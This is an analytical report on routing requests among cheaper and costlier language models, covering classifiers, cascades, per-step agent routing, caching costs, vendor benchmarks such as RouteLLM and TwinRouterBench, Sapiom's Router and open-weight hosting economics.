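The simplest routers estimate difficulty with a fixed formula. The software library ractogateway gives a request up to 50 points for length and up to 50 for words that suggest a complex task, such as "analyze", "compare" and "implement". The total determines which model gets the request. The calculation is almost instant and needs no extra model call, but the contract question would score close to zero and go to the cheapest model. Companies often add a rule that sends legal, medical or financial questions to a stronger model regardless of the score.

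Someone also has to decide which models the router can choose from. In LiteLLM's *Auto Router*, part of a software package that connects applications to many models, the customer chooses the models for each tier. For each request, the router picks a tier and then a model from that tier.

### Learning from examples

A trained classifier learns from past requests which ones a cheap model can handle. The best-known early example is from Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*. They built routers that chose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a much cheaper open-weight model, as follows:

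1. They collected 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.
2. Few votes covered any particular pair of models, so they sorted the models into ten tiers. They called the top two tiers strong and the third weak.
3. They trained the router to estimate, from the request alone, the probability that a strong model's answer would win.
4. They set a threshold. The router sent a request to GPT-4 if the probability reached the threshold, and to Mixtral otherwise.

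Raising the threshold saves money by sending more requests to Mixtral. The best router on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, was also trained on about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. It sent 13.4% of the questions to GPT-4 and scored 8.8, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4 alone.

Ong and colleagues describe this as a 3.66-fold saving at 95% of GPT-4's quality. The saving is relative to a router that chose at random and needed GPT-4 for 49% of the questions to get the same score. Compared with sending everything to GPT-4, the saving at their prices would be about sevenfold. Mixtral alone would have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score, so reaching 95% meant recovering only half the gap between the two models.

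The results were much weaker on questions with a correct answer. By the same measure, the best saving was 1.41-fold on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at 92% of GPT-4's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 1.49-fold at 87%.

The main reason was probably that the training data, from Chatbot Arena, contained few questions like these. Routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes did little better than chance on MMLU. Adding about 1,500 exam questions to the training data cut the share of calls the best router had to send to GPT-4 from 45% to 35%. The routers worked better with new models than with new kinds of question. On MT Bench, they did about as well with two Claude models they had not been trained on.

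GPT-4 and Mixtral are long out of date, but a company that buys a router today still has to check whether the router was trained on tasks like the company's own. Running even the most expensive router that Ong and colleagues tested added at most 0.4% to the cost of using GPT-4.

A classifier may also need earlier messages. If a user writes "now do the same for the other one", that message alone doesn't show how hard the task is. In a test of such follow-ups reported in LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks*, a classifier given only the latest message matched the reference tier 14% of the time. Including two earlier turns raised this to 78%, and including more history didn't improve it.

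### Trying a cheap model first

A cascade avoids some of the guesswork by sending a request to a cheap model first and checking the answer. If the answer fails the check, the router sends the request to a more expensive model.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced this approach for language models. In its main example, a system classified financial headlines by whether the gold price was going up, down or neither. The system first sent each headline to GPT-J, a small model. A separate, even smaller model estimated how likely the answer was to be correct, and the system accepted any answer that scored above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to a second cheap model, J1-L, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.37. It sent only the remaining headlines to GPT-4.

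This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because the models made different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, a given cheap model was right and GPT-4 was wrong. Another version matched the best single model's accuracy on the same task at 98% lower cost, which is the paper's main result. But GPT-4's input price in 2023 was 150 times GPT-J's, and the task had only four possible answers, which made the models' answers unusually easy to check.

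With two models, the expected cost per request is

c_small + c_check + e·c_large

where e is the share of requests that the router passes up to the large model. Every request pays for the small model and the check. Suppose these cost 1 cent and 0.5 cents, and the large model costs 10 cents. If e is 0.3, the average request costs 4.5 cents, less than half the price of using the large model alone. If e is 0.9, it costs 10.5 cents, and the customer would have done better to skip the small model. The break-even point is 0.85. Requests that the router passes up also take longer, because the two models run one after the other.

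A cascade's quality depends heavily on the check. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time, independently of each other. A perfect check would raise the pair's accuracy to 75%, since the second model gets a chance to correct every mistake by the first. A check that accepts everything leaves accuracy at 50%, though it makes the cascade look very cheap. Many automatic checks are closer to accepting everything than they appear. If a model extracts an account number from an invoice, software can easily confirm that the format is right, but the number may still be wrong.

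The large model's average accuracy also overstates how well it will do in a cascade, because it receives only the requests that the small model failed. Suppose half of all requests are easy and both models always get them right, while the small model fails all the hard ones and the large model solves 20% of them. The large model's average accuracy is 60%, but it will solve only 20% of the requests that reach it.

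Later methods replace the separate scoring model. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes AutoMix, in which the small model checks its own answer, and a method that accepts an answer when several models agree on it. The paper also warns that cascades save little when the small model often fails.

Checking is harder with agents because they take actions as well as give answers. In the parcel job, the check has to happen before the agent sends the text message, because nobody can take the message back. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), an early cascade for agents, moved to a stronger model if the weaker one kept producing output in the wrong format or repeated the same action too often. These checks cost almost nothing and catch an agent that is stuck, but they miss wrong actions that look sensible.

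### Choosing models within an agent's run

RouteLLM and FrugalGPT treat each request as a separate question, but the calls in an agent's run depend on one another. The simplest way to use several models in one run is to assign a fixed model to each phase. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that ten agents used several models, mainly because of cost, and only two used a single model throughout. Aider, one of the ten, uses a weaker model to write summaries and the short notes that accompany code changes. OpenCode, another, lets developers choose different models for exploring, planning, building and summarizing.

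If the shop always used a frontier model for the complaint and the reply, it wouldn't have to predict how hard each complaint was, but it would pay frontier prices for the easy ones too.

*AgentRouter* (2026) chooses a model at each step. A small classifier looks at five features of the step and picks one of four model tiers in less than 5 milliseconds. In the paper's tests, this cut costs by 72% and quality by less than 3%. But *TurnCost* (2026) points out that those runs had only 4 to 12 steps, and that the AgentRouter paper gave output prices for its models but not input prices. Input usually accounts for most of the cost of a long coding run, so the result may not hold for such runs.

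Choosing a model at every step is also harder to get right, because the router has to judge whether using a particular model now will spoil the final result dozens of steps later (*MTRouter*, 2026). MTRouter learns to make this judgment from records of past runs. Even with such records, it is hard to know which steps a cheaper model could have handled. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests this by giving a step to a cheaper model and completing the whole task. If the task still succeeds in the same number of steps, it counts the cheaper model as good enough for that step.

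Some methods choose less often. *RSI-Router* (2026) picks a model for each subtask, which may cover several steps. *SWE-Router* (2026) reads the agent's first few turns before it decides, because a bug report often doesn't show how hard the bug is to fix. The files and error messages the agent sees in those turns provide more information.

If the router switches models partway through a task, the new model has to continue the first model's work. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied this in coding agents with pairs of Claude and GPT models. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, giving it less of the weaker model's history improved the balance of cost and quality. Shortening the history saved more money, while removing it recovered more quality. The weaker model's mistakes and dead ends probably mislead the stronger one.

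Switching also affects the cache. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) notes that FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and two newer routing methods from 2025 all treat a model's price as fixed. *SCX Router* (2026) estimates the cost of the next call in a way that takes the cache into account:

cost = r·H + p_in·N + p_out·O

H is the number of history tokens, N is the number of new input tokens, and O is the expected number of output tokens. p_in and p_out are the model's input and output prices. For the model already in use, r is the low cache-read price while the cache is still valid. For any other model, r is the full input price.

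At call 47 of the 50-call run described earlier, the agent has 100,000 tokens of cached history and 2,000 new ones. With Claude Fable 5.2, that call costs about 6 cents, including the cost of storing the new text. Switching to the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 would raise the cost of the call to 52 cents, because Opus would have to process and store the whole history. After that, Opus would save 2 cents per call, so it would need 23 more calls to recover the extra 46 cents, but only three calls remain.

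Switching to a much cheaper model can save money immediately. Elbakoury and colleagues assume a small model priced at 20 cents per million input tokens, which could read the whole history for 2 cents and write its reply for a fraction of a cent. The agent could also return to Fable afterward without starting again. *Switchcraft* (2026), which studies routing for calls that use tools, notes that the first model's cache is still available after a switch, although it won't include what happened in the meantime. The paper also found that staying with the current model where possible cost 7.3% more than choosing again at every turn, even with caching counted. A good router for agents therefore has to weigh the price difference against the length of the history.

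### What Sapiom discloses about Router

To use Router, a developer changes two lines of code that set the address where the agent sends its model calls and the key, which now comes from Sapiom. The agent can keep sending requests in OpenAI's format. With Sapiom's older AI Model Access service, the developer specifies the model for each call in the code, but the sample Router request doesn't include a model name because Router chooses the model.

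Sapiom says Router weighs factors including the kind of task, the size of the input and context, company policy, and the models' cost, quality, speed, reliability and availability. Router sends simple tasks to an "efficient" model, moderate ones to a mid-tier model and hard ones to a frontier model. It also has routes for retries and fallbacks, and a "policy hold", presumably for requests that break the customer's rules. Sapiom records each call's route, so a developer should be able to see afterward how Router handled it.

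Sapiom doesn't explain how Router turns these factors into a choice. Router could estimate difficulty with a formula, a trained classifier or another language model. The company also hasn't published the thresholds, the models in each tier, or how often Router picks a model that is too weak. The retry route might be a cascade that resends a request to a stronger model when the first answer is poor, or it might only repeat calls that failed for technical reasons.

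Sapiom says that Router decides "per request", but it doesn't say whether Router considers what a model already has in its cache. This is the biggest gap for long runs, because if Router ignores the cache, it could make the kind of switch that turned a 6-cent call into a 52-cent one. A customer could find out by sending a long run through Router and checking the recorded routes and costs.

Router may also depend on work that Sapiom does for each customer. Albergotti reports that Sapiom ran a series of evaluations for Polsia before reducing Polsia's bill. Testing the customer's own tasks would make sense, given how badly the RouteLLM routers did on unfamiliar questions. If Router does depend on this work, a new customer that only changes the address and key might save less.

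Like Sapiom, Microsoft published little when it announced its model router. According to InfoQ (2026), the announcement gave no figures for accuracy, savings or delay. However, Microsoft has published free software that lets customers measure quality, cost and speed themselves, and each response from the router includes the name of the model that produced it.

### Decision models

A router that uses an ordinary language model to judge each request adds a delay and a small cost to every call. Decision models, a type that appeared in September 2026, do this faster. The developer sends a description of the situation and a fixed list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text.

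TypeSafe AI, a startup, released the first of them, Jev, on 14 September. A router could use Jev to estimate which of three tiers a request needs, and Jev might give 70% for the efficient model, 25% for the mid-tier model and 5% for the frontier model. The router could then use the efficient model only when that model's probability was above a threshold, much as RouteLLM does. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by TypeSafe's founder (Almeida, 2026), gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Jev can only give answers that are on the list, but it can still choose the wrong one, despite Almeida's claim that it "can't hallucinate".

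On 18 September, LiteLLM compared Jev and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, as classifiers for its router. Each model sorted the same 80 invented requests into tiers three times.

| | Jev | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the expected tier | 95% | 74% |
| Median response time | 127 milliseconds | 688 milliseconds |
| Cost of 240 decisions | $0.008 | $0.199 |

Jev was 96% cheaper, but that matters little for the total bill because Haiku costs less than a tenth of a cent per decision, compared with 6 cents for the Fable call above. The time saved is more useful and would be about 28 seconds over a 50-call run. The gain in accuracy could be worth more than either, because choosing the wrong tier leads to an overpriced call or a bad answer.

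The accuracy figures are weak evidence, though. LiteLLM wrote both the requests and the expected answers, and nobody independent reviewed them. Haiku might have done better with different instructions, but LiteLLM didn't try any. A good classifier would be most useful on borderline requests, and the test had only eight of those, too few to show a clear difference between the models. LiteLLM also didn't measure whether Jev's choices led to lower bills or better answers.

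Dubois (2026), a developer at IBM, found a similar limit when he used Jev to direct customers' requests to specialized agents in a car-rental assistant. *Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2* reports that clear requests worked on the first try, but ambiguous ones did less well. The router could send each request to only one agent, so Dubois changed the questions it used and let it pass a request to several.

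Decision models can also serve as the check in a cascade. Dubois's assistant checked each reply with a yes-or-no question, and Microsoft now offers its own decision model as a judge of AI output, as *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) describes. In the earlier cascade example, a nearly free check would lower the average cost from 4.5 cents to 4 cents. That saving would not be worthwhile if the new check let more wrong answers through.

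Microsoft released that model, Decision-1, on 9 October at the same price as Jev. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft built it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. A summary on a Korean developer forum, *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), reports two comparisons. On 36 benchmarks that Microsoft selected, Decision-1 averaged 83.5% and Jev 82.3%. On the independent JevBench, Jev led with 77.1, ahead of OpenAI's decision model with 73.5 and Decision-1 with 70.8. Microsoft released version 1.1 on 18 November.

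At least one of these models, Decision-1, can't process a long history all at once. It accepts only 32,768 tokens at a time, and the example agent's input exceeds that limit at its thirteenth call. From then on, a router built on Decision-1 would have to evaluate each step from an excerpt or summary. This may be enough for many steps, since LiteLLM's classifier needed only two earlier turns to interpret most follow-up messages.

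*Staying ahead of the cost-quality curve*, a post on Sapiom's engineering blog, introduces Jev with the words "Smarter, faster, cheaper". This suggests that Sapiom uses Jev or plans to, most likely to classify requests in Router. But Jev came out almost six weeks after the funding round, so it probably did not contribute to the savings that Zerbib described in August.

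## What routing saves and what it does to quality

In published tests, good routers have typically cut costs by 20% to 60% while completing about as many tasks as the best single model. The tenfold cut that Zerbib described for one Sapiom customer is far larger. Companies that sell routers ran several of these tests, some of them on fewer than two dozen tasks.

### Vendors' tests with coding agents

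Factory (2026) sells a coding agent called Droid and a router that picks a model for each session. Factory compared the router with Claude Opus 4.7 on two sets of programming tasks, Legacy-Bench and the 89-task Terminal-Bench 2. It also tried settings that sent more of the work to cheaper models.

| Router setting | Test | Cost, relative to Opus | Tasks passed, relative to Opus | Cost per passed task, relative to Opus |
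|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | Terminal-Bench 2 | 80% | 99% | 80.5% |
| As sold | Legacy-Bench | 75% | 96% | 78% |
| Most aggressive | Terminal-Bench 2 | 56% | 81% | 69% |
| Most aggressive | Legacy-Bench | 30% | 49% | 61% |

(The last two figures in the final column follow from the others. Factory published the rest.)

The router moves the easiest sessions off the frontier model first, so the first savings barely reduce quality. Further savings reduce it quickly. On Legacy-Bench, the router as sold saves 25% of the Opus bill and loses 4% of Opus's passes. The aggressive setting saves another 45% of the bill but loses another 47% of the passes. Factory averaged several runs of each test, which makes the figures more reliable, but it reports them only relative to Opus, so readers can't tell how many tasks Opus passed.

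LiteLLM ran a smaller test on 21 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, trying five methods for its router to choose among three Claude models. The table shows three of those methods, along with each model used alone.

| Set-up | Solved, of 21 | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 only | 16 | $19.74 | $1.23 |
| Router, GPT-5.4-mini reads the latest user message | 16 | $14.34 | $0.90 |
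| Router, fixed rules | 14 | $11.11 | $0.79 |
| Router, GPT-4o-mini reads the last six messages | 13 | $17.23 | $1.33 |
| Sonnet 5 only | 12 | $9.76 | $0.81 |
| Haiku 4.5 only | 7 | $4.24 | $0.61 |

LiteLLM's headline result is the second row, which matches Opus at 27% lower cost. But 21 tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good. Solving 16 of 21 is consistent with a true success rate from about 55% to 89%. LiteLLM also chose the best of five routers after seeing the scores, and the worst of the five cost more per solved task than Opus alone. Bai and colleagues found that costs also vary widely between attempts at the same task.

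*Subtask-Specific Routing*, by Khalil, a product engineer at LiteLLM, reports the largest saving in the company's agent tests. His experimental router chooses a model based on what the agent is doing. It uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, a very cheap model, to read and search files, Haiku to run tests, and Opus to write code. On nine real software problems, the router cut the bill by 46%, from $2.82 with Opus alone to $1.51.

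Those nine are the problems, out of twelve, that both set-ups solved. Khalil's list of what each model cost over all twelve totals $3.12, so the three problems he left out of the comparison cost the router $1.61, more than the other nine together. He doesn't say what Opus spent on those three or whether it solved them, so the saving over all twelve could be much larger or smaller than 46%. Khalil says that twelve tasks is a small sample and that he wants more data before drawing firm conclusions.

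### How little the prompt reveals

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* ran 300 single prompts through three Gemini models at different prices. The prompts covered chat, code, and reasoning questions with checkable answers. LiteLLM then calculated how well each router would have done by choosing among the saved answers.

One router scored each prompt's complexity with fixed rules based on features such as code and words that suggest reasoning. Given one prompt that the cheap model could handle and one that it couldn't, the score ranked them correctly 52.4% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The rules sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model, which was good enough for only half of them, though it was good enough for 90% of the reasoning questions.

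LiteLLM also included a control that assigned prompts at random but used each model as often as the rule-based router did. The difference in quality between the control and that router was small enough to be due to chance. A second router, which compared each prompt with labelled examples, did clearly better than the control. It saved 58% and answered 82 of the 90 reasoning questions correctly, as many as the most expensive model.

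Using the cheapest model for everything saved 97% and still got 81 of those 90 right. The rule-based router cost about 16 times as much and got only 71 right, because it sent most prompts to the middle model, which cost 14 times as much as the cheap one and gave worse answers. The cheap model did less well on the other prompts, where an AI judge compared its answers with the expensive model's. But that judge is a weak measure, since its verdicts were inconsistent on 32% of pairs when LiteLLM reversed the order of the answers.

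Bug reports seem just as uninformative. *SWE-Router* tested three simple classifiers that read only the report and predicted whether a cheap model would fix the bug. By the same measure as LiteLLM's, they scored 48% to 57%, depending on the classifier and the model. A more elaborate version reached about 62%.

### Tests by researchers

The broadest comparison, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested routers on ten sets of questions with 13 leading models. Its baseline was GPT-5, the most accurate of the 13. The best router, Avengers-Pro, which some of the same researchers appear to have built, matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers failed to beat GPT-5. FrugalGPT, the cascade described earlier, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from its own list of models, so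 its result isn't fully comparable.

Routers do worst on questions that few models can answer, where the choice of model matters most. In a related test with 20 small models, Li and colleagues looked at questions that at most three of the models could answer. Two of the leading routers sent less than a quarter of these questions to a model that answered correctly.

These were single questions, and an agent's run is harder to route. *TwinRouterBench* includes live runs in which routers chose a model for every call while an agent fixed 100 real bugs:

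| Set-up | Bugs fixed, of 100 | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 only | 74 | $54.73 |
| UncommonRoute, trained on labelled steps | 75 | $25.66 |
| SR-KNN, matches requests to similar examples | 75 | $55.61 |
| UncommonRoute, fixed rules | 73 | $172.56 |

The trained router saved 53%, which is the best evidence here that routing can work within an agent's run. The rule-based version of the same router cost three times as much as Opus alone. Opus was the most expensive model available to it, so the extra cost must have come from additional calls, longer outputs or lost caching. All four set-ups fixed nearly the same number of bugs, so checking quality alone would not have revealed the extra cost.

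The 53% may not carry over to other work, because all 100 bugs came from two projects, and 82 of them came from Django, a popular web framework. The test also isn't fully independent, because Commonstack AI, the company behind UncommonRoute, hosts its code.

*Switchcraft*, mostly by Microsoft researchers, reports a similar saving on a narrower task. Its router chose among eight models, each of which had to produce exactly the right tool call. The router was right 78.3% of the time, versus 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. Part of the saving came from declining 9% of the requests, which the test counts as free, though in practice someone would still have to deal with them. On requests kept out of training, the router still slightly beat each individual model, at about a fifth of the cost of the strongest ones.

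### How small errors add up

A slightly less reliable model can do great damage over a long run. Suppose every step has to succeed, each succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance of finishing n steps is then

p^n

With 99% reliability per step, an agent finishes a 50-step run 61% of the time. With 98%, it finishes 36% of the time. A router that gave 30 of the 50 steps to the 98% model and the rest to the 99% model would finish 45% of its runs. A test of single steps would hardly detect the difference between the models.

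*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same formula, small improvements in per-step reliability let a model finish much longer tasks. The chance of finishing drops below half at 35 steps with 98% reliability, at 69 steps with 99%, and at 693 steps with 99.9%. A frontier model that looks barely better on short questions may therefore be worth a much higher price on long tasks.

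Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. They can notice a mistake and fix it, but one mistake can also lead to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B, a small open-weight model, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. The formula predicts 33% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22%. Average success across all ten models fell from 76% to 50.5%, while applying the formula to the 76% average gives about 34%. Errors do compound over longer tasks, but the formula can overestimate or underestimate the effect.

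### Cost per completed task

Because failed runs cost money too, a low price per call can be misleading. *Efficient Agents* (2025) uses a measure called cost-of-pass:

cost per completed task = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

The 50-call run described earlier costs $2.65 on Claude Fable 5.2. If it succeeds 61% of the time, each completed task costs $4.38. A model that costs 20% less per run but succeeds 36% of the time costs $5.82 per completed task. It would have to cost about 40% less per run than Fable 5.2 to match its cost per completed task.

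A weaker model may also need more steps. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano, the weakest model in the test and the cheapest per token, averaged 78 calls and 144 minutes per task. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 56 calls and 47 minutes. Failed runs cost 27% more than successful ones. In Khalil's test, the router needed 205 calls for work that Opus did in 112, but most of the extra calls were so cheap that the total cost still fell.

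A model with a lower price per token often costs more to run. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found this in about one in three of 336 comparisons, mainly because some models write much more hidden reasoning than others.

Even so, cheap models often remain cheaper per completed task. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) had five models do the same software task. Four of them used between 75,000 and 84,000 tokens per completed run, while the cost varied elevenfold. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all three trials. GLM 5 Turbo solved 57% of tasks at $0.58 each, and GPT 5.4 solved 60% at $2.69 each. GLM 5 Turbo is the better buy for a company that can accept a success rate three points lower.

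Cost per completed task has a flaw of its own, because it treats a failure as costing nothing beyond the tokens. In LiteLLM's test, Haiku had the lowest cost per solved task, yet it failed two thirds of the tasks. Factory's aggressive settings also look best by this measure. A fuller version adds the damage:

cost per task = cost of one attempt + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure

A failure might take up a developer's time or lose a customer. In LiteLLM's test, Opus alone is a better choice than Haiku alone once a failure costs more than $1.72, which buys a minute or two of a developer's time. TwinRouterBench adds 60 cents for each unfixed bug, which is probably far too little for most companies.

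In SWE-Router's data on 500 real bugs, DeepSeek V3.2 fixed 62.4% for $22.60 in total, or 7 cents per fix. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 70.4% for $391.30, or $1.11 per fix. Using Gemini instead of DeepSeek therefore cost about $9 for each of the 40 additional fixes. That is more than a hundred times DeepSeek's average, but it could still be less than paying a person to fix those bugs.

On very long tasks, most of the money can go to failed attempts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested models on tasks that took an average of 262 calls. For every model, between 83% and 99% of the total cost came from tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't. Including failed attempts, its cost per solved task was $838, compared with $19 for Hunyuan hy4, a weaker model. Detecting hopeless tasks early or setting a spending limit might save more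 on such tasks than choosing a better model.

*TurnCost* also suggests that the number of steps deserves more attention, since it explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale) across 600 coding runs. Some of that is inevitable, because every step adds a charge. But cost also grew faster than the number of steps, because each step repeated the earlier history.

### The price of switching

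In those 600 runs, about 98.6% of the input could come from the cache. A cheaper model therefore has to compete with the current model's cached price, which is far below its list price.

Suppose cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, and a cheap model charges a fifth of what the current model does. For each token of history, the current model costs 0.1 units. The cheap model has nothing in its cache, so it costs 0.2 units. One call to the model that looks 80% cheaper therefore costs twice as much for input. If the agent switches for only one call, it saves on input only when

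the cheap model's normal input price < the current model's cached price

Anthropic's recent price cuts have made this condition harder to meet. Cached history on Fable 5.2 costs a fortieth of the list price, so a model with a fifth of Fable's list price would cost eight times as much to read the same history on its first call, when it has nothing cached.

Staying with the cheap model spreads out the cost, because its own cache starts working on the second call. If both models charge a tenth for cached text, the switch pays for itself on the third call. If both charge a fortieth, it takes ten calls. (These figures ignore new text, output and any charge for storing text in the cache.)

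In one TwinRouterBench example, a router used cheaper models for the first eight calls of a 13-call run, then switched to the most expensive tier. The ninth call cost 3.7 cents, almost two thirds of the routed run's total. It would have cost 1 cent if the run had used the expensive tier from the start. The routed run was still 40% cheaper overall, but its history was only about 5,000 tokens long. With a 100,000-token history, which many coding agents have, one such switch could erase the savings from many cheap calls.

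Caching also makes some published savings hard to trust. TurnCost estimates that charging all input at the normal price overstates the cost of a long coding run about sevenfold when caching works almost perfectly. Comparing a router with that inflated baseline can exaggerate its savings. This is one reason to trust the measured bills in TwinRouterBench more than the larger saving that *AgentRouter* reported without input prices.

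A router can lose part of the cache and still save money. In LiteLLM's 21-task test, the best router changed models on 54% of calls, and the share of input that came from the cache fell from 89% to 78%, but the router still cost 27% less than Opus alone. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) proposes converting stored text so that one model can reuse another's cache. That would prevent much of the cache loss, but only among participating providers.

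### Switching less often, or not at all

Router makers have mostly responded by switching less often. Factory chooses one model for a whole session and moves to a stronger one only if the first does poorly. Khalil's router changes models only after the agent has made two calls in a row for a new kind of work, so briefly reading a file during an edit doesn't trigger a switch. SWE-Router switches at most once, after the agent's first few steps. If it does, the strong model starts again from the original request, which discards the cheap model's work but keeps its mistakes out of the history.

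Another option is to keep the main model in place, which preserves its cache, and give a cheaper model only a small part of the work. TurnCost tested a simple version in which a cheap model shortened the results of searches and commands. This saved 11% to 19% when the cheap model handled nearly every result. Cutting the results short without a model saved as much, but the study didn't measure how either method affected quality.

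The other common answer is to test on the customer's own tasks. LiteLLM invites customers to compare its router with their current model on their own work, and Factory lets administrators describe which jobs are routine and which need a stronger model. Switchcraft reports spending about $2,300 on thorough testing, which ran 99,000 requests through all eight models, and calculates that the router would need to handle about 600,000 requests to recover that cost. A company making 10,000 calls a day would recover it in two months, but a small customer might never do so.

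Testing may also show that a company doesn't need a router. *Model routing is an evaluation problem* (Lei, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) argues that one well-chosen model is enough when an agent's tasks are similar in difficulty. Its example is an agent that sorts internal support requests. Beyond a certain level, a better model adds little to that work, so the company can test every candidate once and keep the cheapest one that is good enough. It then has no classifier to maintain and doesn't lose the cache by switching models.

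They recommend delegation for work that varies more, such as software engineering. A frontier model plans the task and reviews the result, and cheaper models do the searching and routine edits. They are sceptical of routers that judge each request in advance. In their internal tests, these routers fitted the tasks used to tune them but judged difficulty poorly in general, though the post gives no figures. Their employer, Mercor, sells the kind of evaluation they recommend.

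LiteLLM's reasoning questions support them, since the cheapest model got 81 of 90 right and the most expensive got 82, but the coding tests mostly don't. In LiteLLM's 21-task coding test, both cheaper models completed far fewer tasks than Opus. The trained router in TwinRouterBench halved the bill without that loss, but its makers first had to train it on labelled steps from similar work.

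## Sapiom's own servers, its prices and its rivals

A router saves money only if it has cheaper models to send work to. Sapiom runs some of those itself, serving open-weight models from its own racks in a San Jose data center. Albergotti presents this as the main difference between Sapiom and other routing firms, most of which pass calls on to other companies' servers. He also says Sapiom charges customers for the computing they use, with no markup on the models.

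The lack of a premium means less than it seems to, because a company that runs a published model on its own machines has no supplier's price to mark up. Any profit is already included in what it charges for computing. Sapiom can't host Claude or OpenAI's frontier models, because their makers keep the parameters private, so it has to buy those calls from outside like any other router. In June, before it launched Router, Sapiom was buying model access through OpenRouter, which is now its largest competitor.

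### What a token costs to produce

AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU server costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the server produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 · h ÷ (3,600 · s · u)

Here h is the hourly cost of the machine, s is the number of tokens it can produce per second at full load, and u is the share of that capacity that customers use.

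Suppose a machine costs $24 an hour and can produce 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour. (Sapiom hasn't published either figure for its own servers.)

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 million | $6.67 |
| 40% | 7.2 million | $3.33 |
| 80% | 14.4 million | $1.67 |
| 100% | 18 million | $1.33 |

Idle hardware is the main risk for Sapiom. If use of its servers drops from 80% to 40%, the cost of every token doubles, and Sapiom can't easily pass that on to customers who can buy the same model elsewhere. Akka, a software company, assumes 40% use in its own cost comparisons because a reserved machine "bills whether or not it is serving".

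Real machines may cost more than $24 an hour. Runware rents Nvidia's B300 GPUs from $3.43 an hour each to customers who sign up for four years and pay half in advance. The price rises to $6.80 on a two-year contract with 30% in advance. A standard server with eight of these GPUs would cost about $27 an hour on the four-year contract and $54 on the two-year one. But the four-year contract requires about $480,000 up front for each server, and the customer is betting that demand will last that long.

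Hosts can fill quiet hours by selling them at a discount. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at half price for customers who will wait up to 24 hours for an answer. That suits a company with many documents to summarize overnight, but the 50-call agent run from earlier could take weeks, because each call has to wait for the one before.

Sapiom can also keep its machines busy by using its Router to send calls to them. One more call to an idle GPU in San Jose costs Sapiom almost nothing, while sending the same call to an outside provider costs the full price. This gives Sapiom a reason to prefer its own machines even when another model would do the job better. Nothing Sapiom has published suggests that Router favors them in this way. Customers can guard against it by checking the recorded routes and limiting which models Router may use.

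Getting 5,000 tokens a second out of a machine also takes skill, especially with the best open-weight models. GMI Cloud, which rents GPUs, says GLM-5.1 uses only 40 billion of its 754 billion parameters for each token, but the machine must hold them all in memory. At one byte per parameter, that is about 754 gigabytes before it stores any customer's text. Agents make this harder because their long cached histories also take up memory. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes Kimi and GLM as "very hard to serve efficiently" for this reason. Cloudflare compresses both the model and the cached text to fit more into each GPU.

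Large customers could do all this themselves, but few have enough work to save money that way. Superlinked, which makes software for running models, puts the threshold at roughly 10 million requests a month for a single GPU and a fairly small model. The consultancy ML6 concludes that self-hosting is cheaper only for "specific, high-volume workloads", because specialist hosts already charge so little. Sapiom can combine many customers' work on the same machines, which gives it an advantage over a customer's own server but not over those hosts.

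### Open-weight models in late 2026

Sapiom didn't name the models it hosts when it announced the round. The main candidates are Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek, and Alibaba's Qwen, all from Chinese companies. Several other hosts sell access to these models by the token. The table shows what the 50-call run would cost on them at the per-million-token prices of Together AI, one of the larger hosts. The same run costs $2.65 on Claude Fable 5.2.

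| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 50-call run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1.03 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $1.00 |
| Muse Spark Open | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | $0.67 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | $0.15 | none listed | $0.47 | $0.45 |
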